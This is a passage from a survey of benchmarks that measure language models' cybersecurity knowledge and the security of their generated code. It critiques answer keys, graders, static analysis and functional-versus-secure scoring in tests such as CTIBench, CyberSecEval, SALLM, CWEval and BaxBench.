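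Alam and colleagues found that all the models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it. The models were weakest on privileges, scope, confidentiality and integrity, and the researchers suggest that the descriptions often leave these details out. If so, a human expert given the same descriptions would make some of the same errors.

### Lookup and inference

NIST's vulnerability database already lists the CWE number and severity vector for the CVE records in these tests, so an analyst would copy them. The models in CTIBench had no search tool and had to answer from the description and memory. That skill matters mainly for new flaws that nobody has labelled yet.

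Alam and colleagues therefore used records from 2024, after the models' training had ended. They also ran the root-cause task on records from 2021, which the models could have seen. Four of the five models did slightly worse on these, so they were evidently not just recalling the database.

But the models may have been relying on memory in another way. One of Alam and colleagues' examples describes a media program as vulnerable to an "XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack". They call the mapping from description to weakness nuanced, but MITRE explains that a text search of the catalogue for that phrase returns CWE-611. A model only has to remember which number belongs to the name. A single accuracy figure combines descriptions like this one with others that give the symptoms without naming the weakness, which do require inference.

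The same group later rebuilt the test with newer and larger datasets as *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025). They take records from live databases, so anyone can generate new items as models get better at the old ones. They also added a task in which the model reads about an attack and lists the ATT&CK countermeasures against it.

| AthenaBench score (%) | Items | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
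|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 3,000 | 78.7 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.0 |
| Root cause | 2,000 | 63.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Severity | 2,000 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Attack technique | 500 | 35.8 | 51.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Threat actor | 100 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 31.0 | 39.0 |
| Countermeasures (F1) | 500 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 28.4 | 32.6 |

Recognising techniques improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while severity hardly moved. The 0.7-point gain there is about 0.05 on the CVSS scale.

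Root-cause accuracy seems stuck just above 71%. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) got 70.9% for the newer Gemma 4 on the CTIBench version in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, their audit of eight security benchmarks. Four quite different models scored within a point of each other, which suggests that the answer key is limiting the scores. CWE has general and specific entries, and often more than one fits a flaw, but the key accepts only one. The task may already be saturated, even though the scores look mediocre.

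The countermeasure scores are low partly for a similar reason. The answer key for an attack that uses Windows' task scheduler, for example, is the four countermeasures that MITRE has linked to that technique. If a model adds a sensible precaution that isn't among them, its precision falls. A model therefore scores best by reproducing MITRE's list, although choosing defences ought to require judgement.

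Threat-actor attribution comes closest to real inference because the analyst has to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence, but memory can help here too. GPT-4 named the right group in 18 of the 31 CTIBench reports from before its training ended and in 8 of the 19 later ones. Alam and colleagues conclude that memorisation plays some part, but with so few reports the gap could easily be chance, and Gemini 1.5 did better on the later reports.

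The newer version has a more obvious problem. Its sample item hides the group's name but lists TOUGHPROGRESS, DUSTTRAP and VOLDEMORT as malware the attackers used. A model that remembers who uses those programs can answer "APT41" without weighing the other evidence.

### SecBench's line between knowledge and reasoning

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SecBench*, tried to separate recall from reasoning. They collected 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions, largely through a public contest, and had a GPT-4 model label each one as "knowledge retention" or "logical reasoning". The model labeled about 91% of the multiple-choice questions as knowledge retention and 63% of the short-answer questions as logical reasoning.

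The labelling rules go largely by a question's surface features. Any question about specific code, a Linux command, or a hypothetical company or analyst counts as reasoning. In one "reasoning" item, an organisation shuts down a risky file-transfer service and the model must name the type of risk treatment. Anyone who remembers the four standard terms can give the answer, "risk avoidance".

On the multiple-choice questions, all 13 models scored lower on reasoning than on knowledge, and Jing and colleagues take this as support for the division between the two. On the short-answer questions, however, 11 of the 13 models scored higher on reasoning, so the labels do not reliably indicate difficulty. Open reasoning questions may allow more acceptable answers, or the grader may reward a fluent explanation more than it penalizes a missing fact.

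Outsiders can check only part of this. The public release has 3,000 questions, including 661 multiple-choice questions in English but no short-answer questions in English. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on those 661 and got scores from 66% to 90%.

### Tests that supply the document

A test can reduce the role of memory by giving the model the facts and asking what follows from them. *SECURE* does this in part. It contains six datasets on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and other machinery. Two of them test recall with 2,036 multiple-choice questions on ATT&CK and CWE. A third gives the model a CVE record and asks whether each of 466 statements about it is true. One statement was that a flaw in a database library came from mishandling JSON *values*, but the record listed JSON *keys* (the names attached to the values). All seven models judged the statement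 true.

A fourth dataset repeats the 466 statements without the records. The flaws were too new for the models to know, so the correct reply was "X", meaning "I don't know". GPT-4 gave this reply 88% of the time, Llama 3 70B 27% and GPT-3.5 8%. This is useful to measure, but the dataset becomes less valid as newer models come out. A current model may well know a flaw from 2024, and would then lose marks for answering correctly.

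The two remaining datasets are meant to test reasoning. In one, the model summarises the risk described in each of 1,000 security advisories. The other gives the model 100 CVSS vectors and asks for their scores, which requires the arithmetic shown in the worked example above. GPT-4 was off by 0.81 on average, even though the calculation has an exact answer. CTIBench avoids such errors by asking the model only for the vector and using a program to calculate the score.

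Later researchers often leave out the harder parts. Berriche and colleagues scored only SECURE's two quizzes and its true-or-false questions that come with records, on which ten recent models got 80% to 93%. *MiST* (2026), a study of extra security training for language models, uses the same three parts. It also uses four AthenaBench tasks, but only the multiple-choice and root-cause parts of CTIBench. A "SECURE" score in a results table may therefore leave out the questions that require reasoning about risk.

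CyberBench, also from 2024, combines ten existing datasets. According to *SECURE*, they cover classification, summarisation, multiple choice and named-entity recognition (finding and labelling names in a text). Alam and colleagues list CyberBench among the tests that mainly measure memorisation. That seems too harsh for summarisation and named-entity recognition, since the model is given the text, but extracting a name from a paragraph is still a narrow task.

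*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, is the most demanding test of this type. It covers work done for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The malware half has 609 questions about logs of what malicious Windows programs did when the researchers ran them on an isolated machine. The other half has 588 questions about 45 threat reports, which the model receives as page images. Llama models drafted nearly all the questions, and security experts checked and edited them.

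The questions are multiple-choice, with up to ten options in the malware half and six in the threat-report half. Several options can be right, and a model gets credit only if it chooses all of them and no others. Models from 2025 scored 23–34% on malware and 43–53% on the threat reports, while random guessing would score 0.6% and 1.7%, respectively. Deason and colleagues corrected a bug in the malware test in October 2025, so malware scores from the first version are out of date.

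All-or-nothing marking makes these low scores hard to interpret. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get a whole ten-option question right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and a six-option question right 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Those are almost exactly the best scores on the two halves. This calculation is rough, because real errors are not independent and many questions may have fewer options, but it shows that the malware half could have lower scores just because its questions have more options.

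It is also unclear how much the answers depend on the logs. Scores barely changed when the researchers shortened the logs to fit smaller models. They may have removed only noise, or models may not need the logs for some questions. In the shortened example they publish, one question is which Windows function most suggests "process injection", which a model could answer from general knowledge. Running every question without its log would show how many are like this.

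Reasoning at length before answering did not raise models' scores as much as it does in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suspect that the models' reasoning training lacked security material. Another possible explanation is that many questions test recall of facts.

### Marking written answers

A script can fail to parse even a short answer with a fixed key. On the CTIBench root-cause task, the script could parse only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, and the scoring rule excluded the other 998, so the score was 100%. Counting those as wrong gives 0.2%. The 70.9% mentioned earlier came from rerunning the task with standard settings and using a language model to read the replies.

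Longer answers need a different scoring method. *SECURE* scores its risk summaries with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Because ROUGE-L compares wording, a correct summary in different words could score close to zero, and a wrong one can score well. In one item, the 19-word reference begins with "Successful exploitation of this vulnerability could allow an attacker to" and then describes reading and writing files outside the program's directory. A model that copied the opening and added "crash the device" would be wrong about the risk, but ten of its 13 words would match. Its score in the usual F1 form would be 2 × 10 / (19 + 13), or 0.63, which is higher than the best model's average of 0.54 over the whole dataset.

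The main argument for using a language model as the grader is that it can recognise a paraphrase. Jing and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, and asked for a mark from 0 to 10. But a grader may make the same mistakes as the models it marks, or give higher marks to answers written in its own style.

SecBench's short-answer scores may be biased towards GPT-4o-mini, the model that graded them. It ranked second of 13 on those questions, behind only GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, but sixth on the multiple-choice questions, which a script can mark. The difference could have other causes, since a model can be better at writing answers than at choosing them, and the two sets contain different questions. A grader from another company would have helped show whether there was bias. Separately, Llama 3 70B scored 21% on the roughly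 80 English short-answer questions, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 73%, which looks like a malfunction.

There is little evidence on whether such graders agree with people. Jing and colleagues checked a small random sample by hand and judged the marks fair, but they give no rate of agreement. Berriche and colleagues report that a second judge, apparently another language model, agreed with 99.6% of their grader's verdicts, and they also checked samples by hand. However, their grader only had to decide whether a reply matched a letter, a catalogue number or a name, which is much easier than marking an explanation out of ten. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. The field still lacks a simple experiment in which several experts and the model mark the same few hundred explanations and the researchers publish how often they differ.

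Even with a reliable grader, scores depend on what counts as correct. The attribution tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench are nearly the same, but they rank the audit's ten models quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.24 (1 would mean identical rankings). Berriche and colleagues mainly blame the scoring rules, because CTIBench can give credit for naming a related group and AthenaBench can't. The tasks have only 50 and 100 items, so chance probably contributes too.

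### Tests that require an investigation

All the tests described so far supply the relevant paragraph or log. An analyst usually has to find it first, and newer benchmarks are designed to include that search.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) covers three stages of threat research: sorting articles by relevance, searching further sources and drafting a report. A review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), counts 488 articles in the sorting stage and 55 web pages in the search stage. Analysts judge the results on criteria such as factual accuracy and whether the stated confidence is appropriate, rather than scoring them by word overlap. The review concludes that good results on structured threat-intelligence tests do not predict good open-ended work. It also notes that all the material comes from one organisation and that the experts' criteria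 are only partly public, so others would find the scoring hard to reproduce.

Other tests give the model tools and let it act as an agent that decides what to do next. In *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, agents read threat reports, query data and write detection rules, which tell a monitoring system what to flag. The researchers stage attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems, so they know what a good rule should catch and can test the agents' rules, much as security tests check code. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) also tests agents on threat investigations, and *SecLog-Bench* (2026) tests reasoning over security logs.

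The clearest published result is from *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026), in which agents hunt for signs of an attack without a prepared question. In its April 2026 results, none of the five models passed. The best reached the required level on 5 of 13 attacker tactics, and the others reached it on none. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* contrasts these results with the strong scores that models get on curated security questions. Developers have released stronger models since April, so the results may be out of date, but a model that can name a technique from a tidy paragraph may still fail to find it in raw data.

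## Secure-coding tests on short pieces of code

A secure-coding test asks the model to write code and then checks that code for security weaknesses. Most of these tests use short tasks, such as finishing one function, because short programs are easy to check automatically. The request usually doesn't mention security, so the score reflects how securely the model codes by default, which a quiz can't measure.

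### Copilot and the 40% figure

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished programs and requested up to 25 suggestions for each. This produced 1,689 usable programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 common software weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
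| One SQL task with small changes to the prompt | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware designs in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

Pearce and colleagues designed each scenario so that a naive but working answer could contain a particular weakness. Much ordinary code has no place for such a weakness. A function that sorts a list of names, for example, can't have a SQL injection flaw. The 40% therefore doesn't measure the share of all Copilot's code that is insecure, though people often quote it that way. It also depends on the mix of tasks, as the spread from 28% to 44% shows.

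The researchers used CodeQL, GitHub's static-analysis tool, where they could and marked the rest by hand. They checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was about, and they did not count a suggestion as vulnerable if it broke off before the dangerous line or called a function that didn't exist. Both choices lower the count of vulnerable programs. The researchers also did not test whether the code worked, so a program could count as safe even if it updated a record it was supposed to delete.

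In the SQL part of the study, the surrounding code strongly affected whether Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. In the basic version, Copilot had to finish a function that removes an email address from a mailing list, and 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When the file already contained another database function, none of 18 suggestions were vulnerable if that function was written safely, and 17 of 18 were if it was written unsafely. Copilot evidently continued in the style of the file, so test makers can change a score substantially through their choice of surrounding code.

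Smaller changes had less clear effects. Adding "in a secure manner" to the comment gave 10 vulnerable suggestions out of 25, and naming Pearce as the file's author gave 11 out of 24. With so few suggestions per version, these differences from the original 6 could easily be due to chance.

### Larger sets of prompts

Other researchers turned the idea into reusable sets of prompts. SecurityEval (2022) has 121 unfinished Python functions, each with a comment describing what the function should do. *LLMSecEval* (2023) rewrites scenarios from the Copilot study as 150 plain-English requests, each with a secure example answer. The requests cover 18 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2021 list of the most dangerous. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) describes both sets as too small and too uniform, and introduces PythonSecurityEval, with 470 prompts from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers.

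The form of a benchmark's prompts limits which models it can test. Some early models had learned only to continue code, so they couldn't follow written requests like those in LLMSecEval. In *SALLM*, Siddiq, Devareddy and Santos (2023) also found that several SecurityEval prompts could not run because they required outside libraries or belonged to a larger project that was missing. Siddiq and Santos had made SecurityEval themselves.

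They count 69 CWE types in SecurityEval and 45 in SALLM, but SecurityEval's total includes some general CWE entries as well as specific ones beneath them, which raises the number of types without adding much variety.

### CyberSecEval step by step

Writing scenarios by hand takes time. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, a benchmark from Meta, automated nearly all of it:

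1. The researchers collected 189 static-analysis rules, which together recognise 50 CWE types in eight programming languages.
2. They ran the rules over a large body of open-source code. One possible find is a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available.
3. They turned the finds into two sets of tests. For a completion test, the model receives the ten lines before the find and continues from there. For an instruction test, another language model reads the find and the lines around it and writes a request for similar code in plain English.
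4. The same 189 rules scan the answer. If any rule matches, the model fails the test. The score is the share of answers in which no rule matches.

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average the rules flagged 30% of the answers.

To check the rules, people labelled 50 answers in each language as secure or insecure. Of the answers the rules flagged, 96% were insecure (the precision), and the rules caught 79% of all the insecure answers (the recall). These figures allow a rough correction to the number of flagged answers. If the rules flag 30 of 100 answers, about 28.8 of those are insecure. That is 79% of all the insecure answers, so the total is 28.8 / 0.79, or about 36. The correction assumes that the rules work equally well on every model. If one model tends to make mistakes in an unusual form, the rules will miss more of them and the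 model will look safer than it is.

The 79% is probably too high as well. The researchers measured it on answers to prompts they had selected using the rules, so the most likely mistake was one the rules already covered. The benchmark doesn't test for weaknesses that have no rule, and if such a weakness appears in an answer anyway, it doesn't lower the model's score.

The rules can also select harmless code. *SeCodePLT* (2024), a later benchmark, had a language model judge whether CyberSecEval's prompts for Python weaknesses described a situation where security matters. The judge accepted 68% of them. For CWE-338, the use of a weak random-number generator, it accepted only 4 of 30. A predictable generator is dangerous when a program creates password-reset links but harmless when a game rolls dice, and a rule that looks only at the call to the generator flags both. The judge applied a strict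 standard, and the paper was promoting a competing benchmark, so 68% may be too low, but the objection is easy to confirm by reading a few prompts.

Bhatt and colleagues' most quoted finding is that models that are better at coding write insecure code more often. Part of this relationship comes from how they measured coding quality. They used BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, to score how closely an answer resembled the original open-source code, in which the rules had already found a weakness. A model that reproduces that code closely will tend to score well on quality and badly on security. They suggest that better models learn more from their training data, including its insecure coding practices, which may be right but can't be established with this measure of quality.

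### How static analysis misgrades code

Three lines of C are enough to show both kinds of error. In one of Pearce and colleagues' scenarios, Copilot had to convert three random numbers to text. This is its preferred answer, cut down to one number:

```c
float a = (float)rand();
char s1[32];
sprintf(s1, "%f", a);
```

Pearce and colleagues count this answer as vulnerable. A number of this type can take up to 47 characters to write out, and `s1` has room for 32, so `sprintf` could write past the end and corrupt the program's memory. But the number comes from `rand()`, which on the researchers' Ubuntu computer returns at most 2,147,483,647. With a decimal point and six decimal places, that takes 17 characters, so the text always fits and nobody could attack this program as it stands. The code is still fragile, because a later programmer might take the number from somewhere else. The verdict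 is defensible because the study looked for weaknesses and explicitly did not consider whether an attacker could exploit them.

If the first line instead read the number from a file that a stranger had uploaded, the stranger could enter a 1 followed by 38 zeros and cause a real overflow. A simple rule that searched only for `strcpy` would miss it, because the program uses `sprintf`. To grade both versions correctly, a tool has to work out where the number comes from and how large it can be. Some tools can do this in simple cases, but the task gets much harder when the number passes through several functions.

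Missed flaws can be far more common than CyberSecEval's figures suggest. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of Copilot's answers to SecurityEval, in which CodeQL found the intended weakness in 18% of the answers and people who read the code found it in 74%. Even if every CodeQL alarm was correct, it caught only about a quarter of the flaws. A ranking based on CodeQL could therefore depend more on which models' mistakes CodeQL can detect than on how many mistakes each model makes.

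### Running the code

SALLM was an early attempt to grade security by running the program, using paired functional and security tests. In Siddiq and colleagues' example, the model has to write a web page that takes a username and fetches that person's public profile from GitHub. The functional test requests a known user's profile and checks the identity number returned. The security test sends `../user/keys` as the username. If the program doesn't validate the username, the two dots redirect the request to a different part of GitHub's service, and the test checks for signs that this happened.

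Tests can contain mistakes, and this example seems to have one. The task specifies the address `/user_info` for the page, but the printed tests request `/github_info`. If the benchmark's own file has the same mismatch, a correct answer fails both tests.

Siddiq and colleagues graded the same answers with the tests and with CodeQL, which makes SALLM one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods. These are the results with the models' randomness set to zero:

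| Share of answers (%) | CodeGen-2B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no weakness | 62 | 49 | 52 |
| Passes the security test | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| Fails the security test | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Passes the functional test | 28 | 42 | 49 |

CodeQL finds no flaws in about half of GPT-4's answers, but only 17% pass the security test. The gap comes mainly from the 30% of answers that neither pass nor fail the test, presumably because the program doesn't run properly. CodeQL flags nothing in most of these broken programs, so they count as clean. Missed flaws explain less of the gap, since CodeQL flags 48% of answers and 53% fail the security test, though these needn't be the same answers.

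Static analysis is still useful when a benchmark runs the code, because some weaknesses barely affect what a program does. If a site scrambles its stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method, logging in still works, and the weakness matters only after someone steals the database. A rule that looks for MD5 in the code finds the weakness at once. SALLM therefore uses CodeQL alongside its tests, and SeCodePLT uses rules to detect some weaknesses.

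CWEval, published in 2025, relies on tests alone. It has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWE types. The model receives a function's first line, a comment describing what it should do and the libraries it may use, and writes the rest. Every task comes with two working reference programs, only one of which is secure, and the tests must distinguish between them. A mismatched address like the one in SALLM would show up immediately, because both reference programs would fail.

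*SeCodePLT* applies similar checks at a larger scale. The current version has more than 5,900 samples in Python, C, C++ and Java, covering 44 categories of weakness. The researchers wrote the Python tasks by hand, took the C and C++ tasks from real vulnerabilities and adapted the Java tasks from an existing test suite. A language model then made up to nine variants of each task by rewording the description and renaming the variables. For each variant, the researchers ran a vulnerable and a repaired version to confirm that only the repaired one passed the security tests. The variants make it harder for a model to rely on memorised text. But a model that misunderstands one task will probably misunderstand its variants too, so the set gives less statistical certainty than its size suggests.

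Amazon's AutoSUIT Bench applies the approach to many more types of weakness, covering 232 CWE types. It runs every program against a functional test suite and a security test suite.

A security test includes only the attacks its makers thought of, so code that passes may still be vulnerable to others.

### Why function and security need one score

Code that does nothing can pass a security test, so a model can improve a security-only score by writing worse code. Something like this happened in SALLM. At one setting, CodeQL flagged 19% of StarCoder's answers and 47% of GPT-4's, and Siddiq and colleagues conclude that StarCoder generated more secure code by this measure. But only 9% of StarCoder's answers passed the functional test, compared with 47% of GPT-4's.

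The effect can also make a security technique look successful. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting models to write safer code, including SecGuide, which adds relevant security guidelines to the prompt. The table converts the paper's percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, back into numbers of programs.

| CWEval, 119 tasks | Ordinary prompt | With SecGuide |
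|---|---|---|
| Programs that compile | 110 | 80 |
| Pass the functional test | 88 | 37 |
| Pass the security test | 54 | 56 |
| Pass both | 51 | 35 |
| Security score | 49% | 70% |
| Functional-and-secure rate | 43% | 29% |

With the guidelines, the security score rose by 21 points, although only two more programs passed the security test. The score rose because it leaves out programs that don't compile, and 30 more programs failed to compile. The functional-and-secure rate, the share of all tasks whose code passes both the functional and security tests, fell by 13 points.

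Yu and colleagues were introducing a competing method, and a more careful setup might have helped SecGuide. Even so, the results show how far apart the two scores can move. Looking only at the programs that work isn't enough either. With SecGuide, 35 of the 37 working programs were secure, but another 82 programs didn't work.

Most of these benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. The same formula works for the joint score if "right" means passing both tests. Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task. Six work, and three of those six are also secure. With one attempt, the chance of a working program is 60% and the chance of a working and secure one is 30%. With three attempts, they are

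$$1 - \frac{\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = 1 - \frac{4}{120} \approx 97\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{\binom{7}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = 1 - \frac{35}{120} \approx 71\%$$

The first figure is realistic for a programmer who tries all three programs and keeps one that works. The second is less realistic because it assumes the programmer can recognise the secure program among the three, and an insecure program looks just like a secure one in ordinary use. The results for a programmer who can't tell them apart and picks any working program are closer to the one-attempt figures, so k = 1 is usually the more realistic setting for security.

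By contrast, SALLM's secure@k counts a task as secure only if all k answers are free of detected weaknesses. If the model in the example had to get all three answers right, on both function and security, its chance would be 1 in 120, or less than 1%. The same ten programs can therefore score 71% or less than 1%, and a reader who sees only "security at 3" cannot tell which measure was used.

### Whether newer models write safer code

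In the largest recent study of the question, Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to test 32 models that seven developers released between early 2024 and August 2026. The researchers collected 100 programs per task from each model, 380,800 in all, using prompts that do not mention security.

In every model family, the newest models write code that is both functional and secure more often than the oldest do. With one attempt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed both functional and security tests about 38% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 66%. But in every family, the share of programs that work is still larger than the share that work and are secure. Among the developers' newest flagship models, the difference ranges from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

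The gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are secure is an incomplete result on its own, because it can stay wide while security improves. With the newer Gemini model, the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94% and the share of secure ones rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed. The gap could also shrink to zero if a model's programs all stopped working.

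Results for individual weaknesses are more informative than the totals. Nearly every model fails on log injection, in which an attacker puts a line break into a message so that the program's log shows a forged entry. The models write the message into the log unchanged. This at least partly reflects how they write code by default, since the safe version takes one extra step and nothing in the prompt indicates that the step matters.

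Some newer models also do worse than their predecessors. On one type of task, earlier models wrote code that searched for a piece of text literally. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write code that treats the text as a regular expression, a search pattern that can include wildcards and repetition. This gives the user more options, but it also lets an attacker write a search that keeps the server busy for a very long time.

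Results also depend on the libraries a language offers. When the task was to check a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to specify which signature method to accept, so almost every Python program specified one. The models presumably understood signatures no better in Python, so part of a benchmark score reflects the design of the library. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend giving models secure libraries to work with.

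Reminders can also help separate what a model does by default from what it can do. Each SeCodePLT task has an optional line that warns of the danger, for instance by saying that the program must check that a file is inside the permitted folder. In a trial on 153 Python tasks, the coding assistant Cursor passed 53% of the security tests without these lines and 67% with them, so it already had the knowledge to avoid some of its failures. But the reminders nearly give the answer away, so the higher figure doesn't show that Cursor could have spotted the danger alone.

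### Veracode's continuing test

Veracode, which sells code-security products, has found much less progress. Its July 2026 results, reported in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026), cover more than 100 models at four points over about a year. The average security pass rate rose from 55% at the start to 56%. The prompts gave no security instructions, and code failed if it contained a vulnerability from the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main risks to web applications.

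Veracode has a commercial interest in bad news about generated code, which is a reason to check the test's design but not to dismiss the result. Repeating the test at regular intervals is a strength because it avoids comparing studies that used different tasks. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the test is good evidence that the average model in Veracode's sample has hardly improved at writing secure code.

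The best models could still have improved a lot. If ten models in a group of 100 each improve by 20 points and the other 90 don't change, the average rises by only two points. The average also depends on which models are included, and adding many small ones would keep it low. A company that uses one of the leading models would learn more from that model's results over time.

The report also contrasts the 56% with the share of code that compiles, which is close to 100%. But code that compiles may still not work. In SALLM's experiments, 89% of GPT-4's programs compiled after automatic repairs, but fewer than half passed the functional tests. The 56% measures only security, so it may include programs that compile and contain no vulnerability but don't do what the user asked.

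### What short tasks leave out

In all these tests, the designers build each task around a weakness they chose in advance, and the grader usually checks only for that weakness. Pearce and colleagues point out that a badly written log-in function can be open to SQL injection and also store passwords carelessly. In their study, a scenario about SQL injection would count such a function as safe once the query was safe, even if it still stored passwords carelessly. In real work, developers have to identify the possible weaknesses themselves, and this is a large part of the job.

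The tests also provide little context, and the test makers have usually assembled it. One SeCodePLT task concerns a program that reads photographs from Nikon cameras. The original code checked that the image's width was neither zero nor too large, but not that it was even. Neither a person nor a model could be expected to know about this requirement without seeing the separate function that decompresses the image, so the benchmark includes related functions in the prompt. That is fair to the model, but it means the model doesn't have to search a large project for them, as a programmer would. Real vulnerabilities often survive because nobody did that search.

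Short tasks also leave the model almost no design decisions. CWEval's prompts specify the function's inputs, outputs and permitted libraries. The model can write the body safely or unsafely, but it can't decide that the program shouldn't handle the dangerous data at all. A web shop, for example, may be more secure if it leaves card numbers to a payment company than if it stores them itself, however careful the code. A test that starts from the first line of a `save_card_number` function can't give a model credit for making that choice.

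Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. A model that leaves a log open to forgery in a ten-line function will probably do the same in a large program, unless a library prevents it. Passing all 119 CWEval tasks shows that a model can write 119 functions safely when someone else has decided what each one covers. Tests that require a complete application, such as BaxBench and LSCBench, leave more of those decisions to the model.

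## Secure-coding tests on whole applications and repositories

A model that writes a whole application has to recognize security risks itself, such as an upload page that can overwrite the server's files or log-in code that stores readable passwords. Researchers test this by asking the model to write a small application from scratch or to fill in a missing part of a real project.

### BaxBench

*BaxBench* (2025), the main test of the first kind, covers backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. Security experts wrote 28 scenarios, such as a service that converts an uploaded ZIP archive to text. The model has to build each one in 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web applications) across six programming languages, which makes 28 × 14 = 392 tasks. The 14 versions of a scenario share security risks, so, like SeCodePLT's variants, they aren't independent tests.

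Each task runs in four steps:

1. The model receives a description of the application and a formal list of its endpoints, the addresses to which other programs send requests.
2. It writes the code. In the original setup it has one reply and can't try the program out first.
3. A script starts the program in an isolated container, and functional tests send ordinary requests to the endpoints.
4. Expert-written exploits attack through the same endpoints. They can also check the server's files, its database and its use of resources.

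The tests never look at the source code, so one set works for all 14 frameworks.

One scenario asks for a calculator endpoint that accepts an arithmetic expression and returns the result. A functional test can send `2 * (3 + 4)` and check for 14. In Python, the shortest working answer passes the visitor's text to `eval`, a built-in function that runs text as Python code. This calculates every expression correctly, but a visitor can also send other code, and the server will run it. An exploit can test for this by sending code that creates a harmless file, then checking whether the file exists. A program that accepts only numbers, brackets and arithmetic signs, and evaluates them with its own small parser, passes both tests.

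Since the exploits cover only attacks that the experts thought of, BaxBench's security scores are upper bounds.

An early version of *BaxBench* reported that OpenAI's o1 wrote working code for 60% of the tasks, and that no model wrote code that was both working and secure for more than 35%. The published version gives o1's rate of working code as 62%. It also reports that exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs on average, and that models did worse in less popular frameworks.

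Scores have since risen a good deal. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's solutions worked and 60% were both working and secure. The paper leaves out one type of weakness, resource exhaustion, so the 60% isn't strictly comparable with the early 35%.

### Three prompts for the same task

One of BaxBench's three prompts doesn't mention security, one adds a general security reminder, and one names the weaknesses that the exploits will target. The last is unrealistic, since few developers could list every danger in advance, but it gives an estimate of how much prompting alone could achieve. Farinha (2026) reports in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* that, in BaxBench's published results, naming the weaknesses raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 produced functional and secure code from 56.1% to 68.6%.

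Farinha reran the 28 scenarios in one Python framework with the same model. One version of the prompt included requirements that a second model selected from Farinha's own security manual without access to the exploits.

| Prompt | Programs that work | Work and are secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
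| Weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 85% |

With 28 tasks, the difference between 17 and 18 is too small to be meaningful. The drop from 26 working programs to 21 is more informative. Six programs stopped working, four of them because their code was stricter than the functional tests allowed. One required a password of at least eight characters, but the test logged in with `pass1`. Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters. Both precautions are reasonable, but BaxBench counted both programs as failures. A functional-and-secure rate can therefore understate security if the functional tests rely on insecure practices.

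Farinha also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that could work in several steps. Without a reminder, it got 16 of 28 scenarios right in one framework and 18 in another, about the same as Opus 4.5 did in a single reply.

### Having a model write the exploits

AutoBaxBuilder automates the experts' work. GPT-5 invents an application and writes its specification, and several models write sample programs for it. GPT-5 then writes functional tests and exploits.

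It is hard to tell whether an exploit succeeds because of the flaw it targets, so the system needs two versions of a program for each exploit, one with the flaw and one without. To create them, the model adds the flaw to a sample program or repairs it there, working from a plain description without seeing the exploit's code. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one.

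Von Arx and colleagues checked the method by using it to write new tests for BaxBench's 28 scenarios. The new functional tests agreed with the experts' on 81% of programs. Some of the disagreement came from two wrong tests and two ambiguous specifications in BaxBench. The new exploits marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the experts' exploits did. The researchers read all 71 new exploits and found only one unsound, so most of the additional programs marked insecure probably are. But the new exploits missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' exploits had caught, mostly ones that stored passwords as plain text.

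The audit also explains the missing weakness type. Resource-exhaustion exploits in both the old and new sets often overload a program with more data than its specification required it to handle, so a program that fails such a test isn't necessarily badly written.

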